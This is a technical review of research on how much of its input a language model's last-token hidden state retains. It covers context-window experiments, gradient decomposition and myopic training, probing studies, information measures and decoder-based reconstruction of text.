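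The experiments used three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B) and six datasets. Three datasets had short texts of up to 1,000 tokens from Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages. The other three had passages of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens from government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The sample was 100 documents from each dataset and 100 positions from each document. Blocking attention to the older tokens shortened the context without changing the position of any remaining token.

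In the long documents, 75 to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The pattern held in seven languages besides English, and for mathematics, medicine and computer code. It also held for smaller models and looser confidence thresholds. The pattern was not an effect of splitting words into tokens, since whole words and word fragments gave similar curves. Adjectives and adverbs relied on distant text slightly more often than nouns and verbs did.

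However, Vakilian and colleagues kept only the cases that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, so the 75 to 80% is a share of those cases, not of all tokens. This selection makes sense for measuring how much context a good prediction takes, but it leaves out every token the model got wrong, including any it missed because it failed to use something far back.

The smallest window was 32 tokens, and for long documents the next was 96, so the experiment can't distinguish a prediction that needs three tokens from one that needs thirty. It also measures how far back the context must reach, while the premise is about how many tokens a prediction needs. If a prediction depends on one name 5,000 tokens back, its minimal context length is about 5,000, although a handful of tokens might be enough. The remaining 20 to 25% are therefore not necessarily counterexamples to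 Badger.

A more serious problem is that the test looks only at the top-ranked token, whereas training rewards the whole distribution. Vakilian and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, which asks for the shortest window whose distribution is close to the one from the full text. Closeness here means a small Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

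Short windows did far worse on this measure. With Llama-3, the share of cases where 96 tokens were enough fell from 75% to 36% for government reports. The share where 64 tokens were enough fell from 81% to 45% for news and from 78% to 32% for Wikipedia.

The results also depend on the distance threshold. At 0.2, most cases still needed only a small part of the text. At 0.1, the distribution was flatter and partly U-shaped, with many cases needing either a small part of the text or nearly all of it. The cases that needed nearly all of it were mainly short texts, and long documents seldom needed their full length.

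Converting the distance into loss helps reconcile the two measures. For two similar distributions, the KL divergence is about four times the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a distance of 0.1 is only about 0.04 nats. A window can therefore fail the strict test while adding almost no loss. This makes the premise a fair approximation for most confident predictions, but it's false if "needs" means that the rest of the text could change without affecting the probabilities at all.

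### From one prediction to all of them

Even if each prediction needed only a few earlier tokens, the predictions together could need all of them, as in the ten-letter text. Suppose that a fifth of the predictions in a 5,000-token continuation each rely on a single, different token from the original text. Together, those predictions rely on 1,000 different tokens.

Running counts show the same gap more starkly. Suppose the next token depends only on how often "the" occurred among the last 100 tokens. The count has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 4.6 nats. But a predictor that stored only the count could not update it, because the count doesn't show whether the token leaving the range was a "the". *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) finds that a predictor tracking such counts has to keep information about each observation until it leaves the range. The paper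 also finds that for certain hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving at random among a fixed set of internal states, a predictor can answer questions about any future event using memory that doesn't grow with how far ahead the event is.

Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a model must store to predict the whole second half of a text. The state it carries over from the first half must hold at least the mutual information between the two halves, so the size of that state must grow at least as fast as $n^\beta$. A recurrent model of fixed size eventually fails this condition, while a Transformer easily meets it because its cache grows with the text. In experiments on old books, a Transformer with 125 million parameters and a fixed-state model of about the same size did equally well early in a 4,096-token passage, but the Transformer did better later.

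With β below 1, this minimum grows more slowly than the text, so it doesn't amount to a full copy of the input. Sharan and colleagues' warning implies that perfect prediction may require much more memory than this minimum. In a Transformer, either requirement applies to the stored keys and values, not to the last-token state.

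## How later tokens shape earlier hidden states

Badger considers one prediction at a time, but the training loss sums the errors of the predictions at every position, and hidden states below the last layer also affect later predictions. In "So long and thanks for", a model could therefore learn to keep information at "thanks" that helps predict later tokens but not "for".

This is the main theoretical reply to Badger. Its strength depends on how much of the training signal passes through later positions, which Rofin and colleagues found a way to measure.

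### Three parts of the gradient

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which states how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Rofin and colleagues choose one hidden state, at position *i* and layer *k*, and sort the gradient by whether it passes through that vector. They compare the ordinary gradient with one computed while the chosen vector stays fixed, so that nothing can pass through it. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position *j*, where the model predicts token *j* + 1, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with the vector fixed ("sg" stands for stop-gradient). Then

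$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

The terms with the vector fixed cancel, so the three parts always add up to the whole gradient. The direct part comes from the position's own next-token prediction and passes through the chosen vector. The pre-cached part also passes through the vector, but comes from predictions at later positions. Earlier positions contribute nothing because they cannot attend to position *i*. The shared part bypasses the vector but still affects what it contains, because the same weights process every position.

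A network with one weight *w* and two positions shows all three. The inputs are 1 and 2, so the hidden states are *w* and 2*w*. The network outputs *w* at position 1 and the sum of both hidden states, 3*w*, at position 2. The targets are 1 and 4, the loss is half the squared error, and *w* is currently 1. The output at position 1 is correct, so the direct part for its hidden state is zero. The output at position 2 is 3, which is 1 too low, so the gradient there is −3. Of this, −1 passes through the hidden state at position 1 (pre-cached) and −2 passes through the one at position 2 (shared). Training will therefore raise *w*, which changes the hidden state at position 1 even though the output there was already correct.

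A position's hidden state can contain information irrelevant to its next token, either because a later position uses that information or because the weights learned to compute it for use at another position and also compute it at this one.

### Training with one part missing

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, which removes the pre-cached part by blocking the gradient from the loss at one position to the hidden states at earlier positions. The model can still use earlier hidden states at later positions through attention, but training no longer adjusts those states to improve later predictions.

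Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help with later tokens. One is pre-caching, where the model computes something at a position because later positions will need it. The other is what they call breadcrumbs, where whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. Myopic training can produce breadcrumbs but doesn't reward pre-caching.

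Rofin and colleagues remove weight sharing by using one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it. Later positions can still attend to the keys and values computed with the earlier weights. If training is also myopic, the earlier weights get no training signal from the later part of the text.

They tried these methods on two small tasks. In Majority, the text begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and continues with ten copies of the most frequent one (ties are broken at random). In Conditioned Majority, it continues with the token that most often came right after an "A". The random tokens are unpredictable, so keeping track of the majority or of where the "A"s were doesn't help a model predict them. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer networks on the first token after the random ones, averaged over ten runs.

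| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights for the two halves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, with separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one attention step, because the tenth position can count the earlier tokens directly. Conditioned Majority needs two steps. In the first, each position records whether the token before it was an "A", and in the second, the tenth position collects the tokens that followed an "A". Recording this doesn't help an earlier position predict its own next token, so a myopic model never learns the two-step method.

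Rofin and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the running majority and the "A" mark from the first layer's hidden states. A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. The probes did worst on models that had neither pre-caching nor sharing, and better when training restored either one.

Wu and colleagues measured a similar effect on a task they designed. Each input $x_n$ is a random number. With probability *p*, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs, and otherwise it is $x_n$. A two-layer network can do this easily if each position computes its own sine in advance, but not if one position has to compute all ten at once. With *p* at 0.01, the loss was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. About 90% of the sines are never needed at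 this setting (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), but the ordinary network learned to compute them anyway, so even a rare later use can be enough to shape a hidden state.

### Which part produced a given feature

Removing a part of the gradient shows what a model can learn without it, but not what each part contributes in ordinary training. To measure that, Rofin and colleagues train a model twice. After the first run, they fit a linear probe for some feature, which gives a direction *w* in the space of hidden states. They then repeat the run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At each step they measure how far the feature still is from its final value,

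$$R = \tfrac12\left(\langle w, r_{\theta}\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

where $r_\theta$ is the hidden state under the current weights and $r_{\theta^*}$ the one under the final weights. The influence of a gradient part *G* is $\langle \nabla_\theta R, G\rangle$, summed over the whole run. It is positive if the part moved the feature towards its final form.

In Majority, the shared part had most of the influence on the running majority while the model was reading the random tokens. This reversed at the tenth token, where the model needs the majority for its next prediction. The running majority feature seems to have appeared at earlier positions mainly because the weights that compute it at the tenth position are also used there.

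### Squares that don't matter for the next move

The board game Othello allows the same test on a richer task. A model reads a game as a list of moves and predicts a legal next move, which requires working out the position on the board. Rofin and colleagues call an occupied square relevant if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and irrelevant otherwise. They trained a six-layer network on random games and computed how much each part of the gradient influenced the hidden states' representation of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

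| Part of the gradient | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The network still learned these squares, but less well than the relevant ones. Probes recovered relevant squares better at every layer, and the gap widened in later layers.

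The pre-cached influence on irrelevant squares is positive but small, and most of the signal seems to have come from shared weights. In this experiment, the network represents a square that is irrelevant now largely because the same computation is useful when the square does matter. The reply to Badger therefore shouldn't rest only on later positions attending to earlier ones. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single training run, covers only the 16 central squares and samples every fourth move. A myopic version of the network trained less stably, ended up less accurate and represented the board much less well.

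In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already shown that such models tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a trained model on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. If the model treats two boards as different, their labels should agree no more often than chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a Transformer scored 0.625 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves. Four other architectures, all recurrent or state-space models, showed the same pattern.

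Next-token training seems to have made this merging worse. A Transformer with random initial weights scored 0.843 at telling boards apart, while the trained one scored 0.624. They scored almost equally at giving identical boards the same label (0.708 and 0.703), so the untrained network did not do better simply by labelling everything differently.

The merging is far from complete, though. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the trained Transformer to say which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The answer depends on every disc, including those irrelevant to the next move. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this doesn't prove that the original hidden states held the whole board. But a model that had discarded every irrelevant disc would be unlikely to outperform the randomly initialized one by so much.

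The decomposition explains both results because the direct part favours information that determines the next move, while the pre-cached and shared parts keep some of the other information.

### Beliefs about the whole future

Othello's legal moves are a crude summary of the future, since two boards that allow the same moves now can lead to very different games. Shai and colleagues work with the complete version, the belief state. This is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the possible conditions of the source that produces the text. If η lists these probabilities and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of moving from each condition to each other one while producing token *x*, the observer's belief after seeing *x* is

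$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know where the cycle started sees "01". The 1 cannot be the random bit, because the random bit always follows a 1. The next token must therefore be the random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the token after it must be 0. An observer who sees "10" has a different belief about the position in the cycle but makes the same next-token prediction, and expects the token after that to be 1 with probability 3/4.

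A Transformer could represent the two situations identically and attend to the earlier tokens once the difference matters. So Teoh and colleagues note that next-token training alone doesn't guarantee that the last-layer hidden state is a belief state.

Shai and colleagues nevertheless found beliefs in the hidden states of their small Transformers. The source whose beliefs remained readable in the last layer has three conditions, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together the points form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the last-layer hidden state to these probabilities reproduced the fractal closely. It also worked when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, all the points fell at the centre of the triangle, so the map alone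 did not create the pattern. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

For the source with two random bits, decoding failed from each of the four layers individually, not just from the last. This complicates the claim that the middle of a network holds information the top has lost. At least in this case, the information was spread over several vectors, so a decoder that read any single one would have missed some of it.

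Shai and colleagues expect that in realistic settings a full belief state would need more dimensions than a hidden state has, so a model would have to store a compressed version.

### How much pre-caching language needs

Both research groups also trained myopic models on ordinary text, with very different results.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset | Simple children's stories written by GPT-4 |
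| Network | 12 layers, width 768 | 4 layers, width 128 |
| Length of each text | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Training texts | 4.6 million, one pass | 256,000, four passes |
| Loss, ordinary training | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Loss, myopic training | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.76 |

An extra 0.12 nats typically costs the correct token about 11% of its probability, and 0.76 nats more than half.

Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model the size of GPT-2. A network that could not attend to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. They also trained a network that attended to the ordinary model's hidden states but optimised only its own next-token predictions. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so optimising for later predictions as well had barely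 worsened the ordinary model's immediate ones.

Rofin and colleagues concluded that coherent text requires pre-caching. Network size is unlikely to explain why they disagree with Wu and colleagues, who found that myopic training hurts performance more in larger networks, because Rofin and colleagues used the smaller network. The two studies also used different texts, and a story may depend more on what came before.

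The two versions of myopic training also differ in where they block the gradient. Wu and colleagues block it at the earlier hidden states, so a later loss can still train the matrices that turn those states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the keys and values are computed. In that case, these matrices are trained only through each position's attention to itself, and not to produce keys and values that suit other positions. Some of the 0.76 nats may come from this extra restriction rather than from the lack of pre-caching. Training both versions on the same text would show whether it does.

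Myopic models may also need more training. According to *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 experiment replied that this would only strengthen their case, because the true disadvantage of myopia would then be even smaller than 0.12. The larger figure may also be too high for the same reason, since it comes from a run of only 1,000 steps.

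Myopic training probably raises the loss of larger models by a non-negligible amount. Wu and colleagues continued training models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using either ordinary or myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the difference in loss grew with model size. However, all of these models started from ordinary training, so the experiment measures how well they can do without further pre-caching, and they may have retained some of what they had already learned. Results on multiplication also suggest that pre-caching matters for harder computations. When Wu and colleagues padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits, the ordinary model became more accurate and the myopic one less accurate. The ordinary model had apparently learned to do useful computation at the extra positions.

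Much less is known about what pre-caching stores. In the story models, Rofin and colleagues examined 20 grammatical features, such as whether a token belongs to a noun or is the subject of a verb. Probes recovered them about equally well with and without pre-caching, and the direct influence was larger than the pre-cached influence at every layer. The only exception among the features they studied was a token's position in the original story, for which the pre-cached influence was larger at the second and third of the four layers. Since simple grammar doesn't depend on pre-caching, something else must account for most of the higher loss. None of the features was the identity of an earlier token, so the experiment doesn't show whether pre-caching makes a hidden state hold more of the wording.

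### Features that act later in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice to trace each feature is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active directions out of many thousands. For each feature, they removed it from the layer 15 hidden state at one position and measured the effect on the predictions that followed. If $d_j$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for token *j* with and without the feature at position *i*, then

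$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

compares the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one. Rofin and colleagues show that *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence close to the end of training.

Among the 14,565 features with a noticeable effect, the ratio *Q* varied widely. A feature for the article "An" had a *Q* of 0.011, which makes sense because "An" narrows down the next word but helps little in predicting later ones. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code had a *Q* of about 13,700, and one for colons and other punctuation had a *Q* of 757. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely than others to have a very high or very low *Q*. The standard deviation of *Q* on a logarithmic scale was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest.

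A high *Q* shows that later predictions depend on a feature, but not that training created the feature for them, since a breadcrumb could also score highly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that middle-layer hidden states contain only what is needed to predict the next token.

A model can evidently pre-cache information that a later position will need without predicting the later token. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden states, and features with a high *Q* tended to contribute less to these predictions.

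### Why the last layer is different

The decomposition has a consequence for Badger's argument that none of these papers draws, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the chosen hidden state is in the last layer. No later position attends to it, so fixing it makes no difference to any loss except the one at its own position. Every term in the pre-cached sum is then zero:

$$\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}} = 0 \quad \text{for all } j \ne i$$

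The direct and shared parts remain. The shared part can still lead a last-layer state to contain information irrelevant to its own prediction, as happened with the Othello squares. But training adjusts the last layer's weights only to improve next-token predictions, each made from a single last-layer state, so it never favors storing information there for another position to use.

Badger's argument is therefore strongest for the vector Badger tested, the last-token state at the last layer. It is weaker for hidden states in the middle layers, which the model also uses for later predictions. This holds even at the end of an input. A causal model computes each hidden state without access to later tokens, so it processes the final token like any other, and its middle layers may still compute information for later predictions.

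Information can remain in the last hidden state even when training does not reward keeping it there. In the sine task of Wu and colleagues, that state contained the sine of the current number and many of the previous raw numbers. These values were left over from lower layers, and the output step did not use them.

The last layer can hold less information than the middle layers even without pre-caching. The colour-and-shape networks of Zhao and colleagues had this difference, although they made only one prediction per example and so had no later losses that could cause it.

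The reply to Badger is also limited in the middle layers. Losses at later positions reward a position for providing information that other positions cannot easily get elsewhere. As in the ten-letter text, that seldom includes the wording of earlier positions. Copying or summarising earlier text helps when a later position would otherwise have too few layers left to do the computation itself. In Conditioned Majority, the useful information was a one-bit mark about the previous token. A position in a real text may accumulate many such marks and summaries, which together could hold a lot of information about the input without containing all of its words.

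## What keeping the input means, and how it is measured

Badger sets out three standards for whether a hidden state keeps its input, and the same model can meet one but fail another.

The strictest standard requires the map to be one-to-one over every possible input. Badger argues that language models fail this standard because their linear maps, normalisation and attention can all turn different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for example, gives the same result for a vector and its double. But this merges two texts only if one produces exactly double the vector of the other. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, under certain conditions, the map is one-to-one for sequences of tokens.

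A model can more easily be one-to-one over a finite collection of texts, such as a training set. To check this, one counts the different hidden states and compares that number with the number of different texts. Badger expects practically every model in use to pass this test on practically any dataset, partly because hidden states have so many dimensions.

Badger's own standard is that someone can recover the text with a feasible amount of compute, up to about 96 hours on an Nvidia V100 GPU or 24 on the newer H100. Most of that time goes into finding the recovery procedure rather than running it. Badger concedes that any such limit is arbitrary, and a model that fails might pass with ten times the GPU time. The procedure also has to work on new texts, so Badger evaluates it on text held out from training. Otherwise, any model that gives each text in the collection a different hidden state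 would pass, because a table could match each state to its text.

If the map is one-to-one, only one input text is correct, but it still has to be computed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this point about the last-layer hidden states of all positions together, and it also applies to a single vector. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ possible five-token texts, which is too many to try them all.

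### Information depends on who is decoding

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard a text is to recover. If a network adds no noise and maps every text *X* to a different hidden state *Z*, then knowing *Z* leaves no uncertainty about *X*. The mutual information is therefore $H(X)$, the entropy of the texts, whether the network's weights are random or trained.

Several studies mistakenly reported that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers falls during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that it cannot fall in such networks. In one case, the input was equally likely to be any of 4,096 examples, so the true value was ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. The earlier studies had sorted each neuron's output into bins, and their estimates depended on the width of the bins.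 With narrow enough bins, the estimates approached 8.3. Estimates with wide bins fell because the hidden-layer outputs for inputs of the same class moved closer together. These outputs remained distinct, but their differences were too small for the wide bins to register.

For example, suppose the last-token state for the ten-letter text is a number between 0 and 1 whose base-four digits stand for the letters. Someone who can only sort the number into four ranges learns at most 2 bits, such as the first letter. All 20 bits can be read by someone who can multiply the number by four, record the whole part, subtract it and repeat. The mutual information is 20 bits in both cases.

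Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does depend on the reader. One first fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use. Usable information is then the amount by which the vector lowers the best loss within that family:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid Z)$$

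Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid Z)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves with the vector, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. If the family contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. In the ten-letter example, the formula gives at most 2 bits for the first reader and 20 for the second.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for anyone who lacks the computing power to break the code. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, although no processing can increase mutual information. Hidden states could be similar, since *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low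 usable information.

The amount of text in a last-token state therefore depends on which decoders are allowed. Badger's limit allows any decoder that someone can train in 96 GPU hours. This only roughly matches the definition, because the definition uses the best predictor in the family and a training run may not find it.

### The entropy ratio

Badger measures what a model's last-token state holds by freezing the model and training a decoder to reconstruct the text from that state. A learned projection turns the single vector into one vector per position, and the decoder gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Its loss is the usual average negative log probability of the correct tokens.

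Losses are hard to compare between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because a larger vocabulary makes guessing harder. Badger therefore divides by the loss of a uniform guess. Such a guess gives each of *V* tokens a probability of 1/*V*, so it always costs ln *V*, and the entropy ratio is

$$H_r = 1 - \frac{\text{decoder loss}}{\ln V}$$

A perfect decoder scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. For a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, Badger gives the loss of a uniform guess as 9.03 nats. A decoder with a loss of 6.214 nats therefore scores 1 − 6.214/9.03, or 0.31. The exact value of ln 8,000 is closer to 8.99, but using it gives the same rounded score.

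The ratio can be above zero even if the decoder ignores the vector, because the decoder can still learn that some tokens are more common than others, such as "the" than "thanks". In the toy vocabulary of four tokens, guessing by frequency gives a loss of 1.21 nats and guessing uniformly gives 1.39, so the ratio is already 0.13 without any information from the vector. A ratio of 0.31 therefore doesn't mean that the vector holds 31% of the text, although Badger describes the ratio as the fraction of the input's information that the vector contains.

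In general, the lowest loss from token frequencies alone is the entropy of those frequencies, $H_1$, as Chung and Kim (2025) state in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. The head start is then $1 - H_1/\ln V$. Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, measured $H_1/\ln V$ on English web text for vocabularies of 16,000 tokens. The ratio was 0.75 to 0.77 for byte-pair encoding and WordPiece tokenizers, and about 0.69 for Unigram. The table applies these values to Badger's loss of 6.214 nats only as an illustration, because they come from other tokenizers.

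| $H_1/\ln V$ | Head start | Loss from frequencies alone (nats) | Loss that the vector saves (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.23 | 6.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 6.23 | 0.02 |

The last column shows usable information per token. The same ratio of 0.31 could mean that the decoder extracted some information from the vector or almost none.

Badger doesn't report the ratio a decoder would get from token frequencies alone, but its results with untrained encoders limit how high that ratio can be. When the hidden states came from a Transformer with random weights, the decoder's loss was 6.643 nats, a ratio of 0.264. A decoder can always fall back on token frequencies, which networks learn easily. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that all four language models it studied came close to token frequencies early in training, before they learned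 anything subtler. So guessing by frequency probably gives a loss of at least 6.643 nats with Badger's tokenizer, and therefore a ratio of at most 0.264. If so, the bottom row is ruled out, and the vector behind the 0.31 must have lowered the decoder's loss by at least 0.43 nats per token compared with guessing by frequency.

However, even an untrained encoder can pass on information about its input. Badger ran the same test on the masked mixer, an architecture that combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention. With random weights it scored 0.343, so its decoder must have read something from the vector. Comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one therefore measures what training added, not how much the vector holds. Giving the decoder a constant vector, or the vector of some other text, would directly measure its score without information about the input.

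Even with the floor subtracted, the measure would not be fair to every tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider three things one would want from a measure of language models:

- with a given tokenizer, only the true distribution gets the best score;
- a model's score depends only on how probable it makes each text, and not on where its tokenizer cuts the text;
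- untrained models all get the same score.

They prove that no measure has all three properties if the tokenizers' untrained models make different predictions. The entropy ratio has two of them, because it scores every uniform guess as zero and ranks models with the same tokenizer by their loss. It therefore has to give identical predictions different scores under different tokenizers.

This matters for Badger's comparison of ready-made models. On 512-token texts, the ratio was 0.419 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.376 for BERT, which reads text in both directions. But the decoder for BERT got slightly more tokens right, 5.96% against 5.30%. Llama's vocabulary is about four times as large, and Chung and Kim found that token frequencies move further from uniform as the vocabulary grows. A larger head start from token frequencies could explain Llama's higher ratio.

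### What each test can prove

Token accuracy doesn't depend on a uniform guess, but it has a floor, which is the frequency of the most common token. Both of Badger's untrained encoders gave 4.67%, which suggests that the decoders mostly wrote the same common token everywhere. A token also counts as correct only in its original position, so a decoder that turned "So long and thanks for" into "long and thanks for all" would score zero. High accuracy on new texts is strong evidence that the vector holds the wording, since the decoder's only other source is a general knowledge of the language. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the wording is missing. If the vector narrowed every token down to 20 equally likely candidates, accuracy would be 5% but the entropy ratio would be 0.67, so both are worth reporting.

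A trained decoder's success is weaker evidence that the input was kept if the decoder also receives the earlier tokens of the text it is reconstructing. In one of Badger's tests, a memory model copies a text and is given the correct preceding tokens at each step. A model that remembers nothing would still get about 42% right through next-token prediction. The test of the last-token state avoids this problem because its decoder receives only the vector.

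When a decoder fails, the information may still be there. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show why with a simple bound. If *T* is whatever one tries to predict from the vector *Z*, then

$$I(T;Z) \ge H(T) - \text{loss}$$

The difference between the two sides is the KL divergence between the best possible predictions and the decoder's predictions. The decoder's performance therefore sets a lower limit on how much information is present, but poor performance doesn't set an upper limit.

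Badger used autoencoders, whose encoders learn to store the text, to check whether the method underestimates what a vector holds. A masked-mixer encoder and decoder trained together recovered 92% of tokens. When Badger froze an encoder of this kind and trained a new decoder for it, the new decoder recovered 77%. For Transformers, the figures were 43.3% and 33.5%. Badger concludes that the method doesn't substantially underestimate what a vector holds. That seems fair when comparing results as far apart as 77% and 5%, but the new decoders missed a noticeable share of what the jointly trained ones recovered. Autoencoders are also an easier case than causal language models, because they are trained to produce vectors so that a decoder can recover the text, while a causal model's last-token state isn't trained for that.

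A probe uses the hidden state to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, rather than to recover the whole text. High accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from the hidden state, but the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore trains the same probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that the probe can only memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

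The right control for a probe depends on what shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a model would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

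Pimentel and colleagues object that there is nothing wrong with memorising, and that one should always use the most accurate probe because it gives the tightest bound. They are right if the question is whether a hidden state contains something at all. A simple, selective probe is more useful for finding out whether later parts of the network could easily use the information.

Their own experiments show how much a strong probe can miss. For Turkish, a probe on BERT's hidden states left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while a probe given only a standard vector for the word, without its context, left 0.23. If BERT's hidden states are all different, each one determines the word, so the first probe did worse even though its input contained all the information in the second probe's input.

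Even a probe that perfectly recovers each word's part of speech shows little about whether the model kept the rest of the text. An English word's part of speech carries 3.6 bits in one study's data, while identifying one token out of 8,000 can take up to 13 bits.

Another kind of test asks for the right text from a list of candidates. With *N* candidates, a correct choice requires at most ln *N* nats, so perfect success on lists of 1,024 shows only that the vector contains at least about 10 bits, half of what the ten-letter text contains. Similarly, Xu and colleagues note that a common way of estimating mutual information cannot give estimates above the logarithm of the number of examples compared at once. The list also determines which information the test requires. If the candidates are on different subjects, the topic may be enough, but if they differ only in one name, the vector has to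 contain that name.

A test that involves picking the input from a list of candidates can fail because of how it compares vectors. Comparing only their directions, as search systems do, can miss small differences. Someone with a copy of the model could compute the hidden state of every candidate and look for an exact match. This would nearly always work, but it only tests whether different texts have different hidden states, which Badger predicts for practically every model. Training a model to pick texts from lists also doesn't force it to keep their wording. In Badger, decoders recovered only about 5% of the tokens from encoders trained for retrieval.

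## Reconstructing text from the last-token state

One way to invert a model is to search for an input that produces the same hidden state as the original text. Badger (2024) tried this with small models in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*. The search started with random numbers in place of the token vectors and adjusted them over 500 steps of gradient descent to bring the resulting hidden states closer to those of the real text. When the search matched only the last-token state, it could not recover texts of 512 tokens. For the 2026 study, Badger replaced the search with a decoder trained on many examples to reconstruct text from that state.

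### How the test works

The decoder usually has the same design and size as the frozen model whose states it reads. In the experiments with small models, training the decoder could also change the frozen model's table of token vectors. If this has any effect, it helps the decoder, because training can slightly adjust the model so that its states are easier to read.

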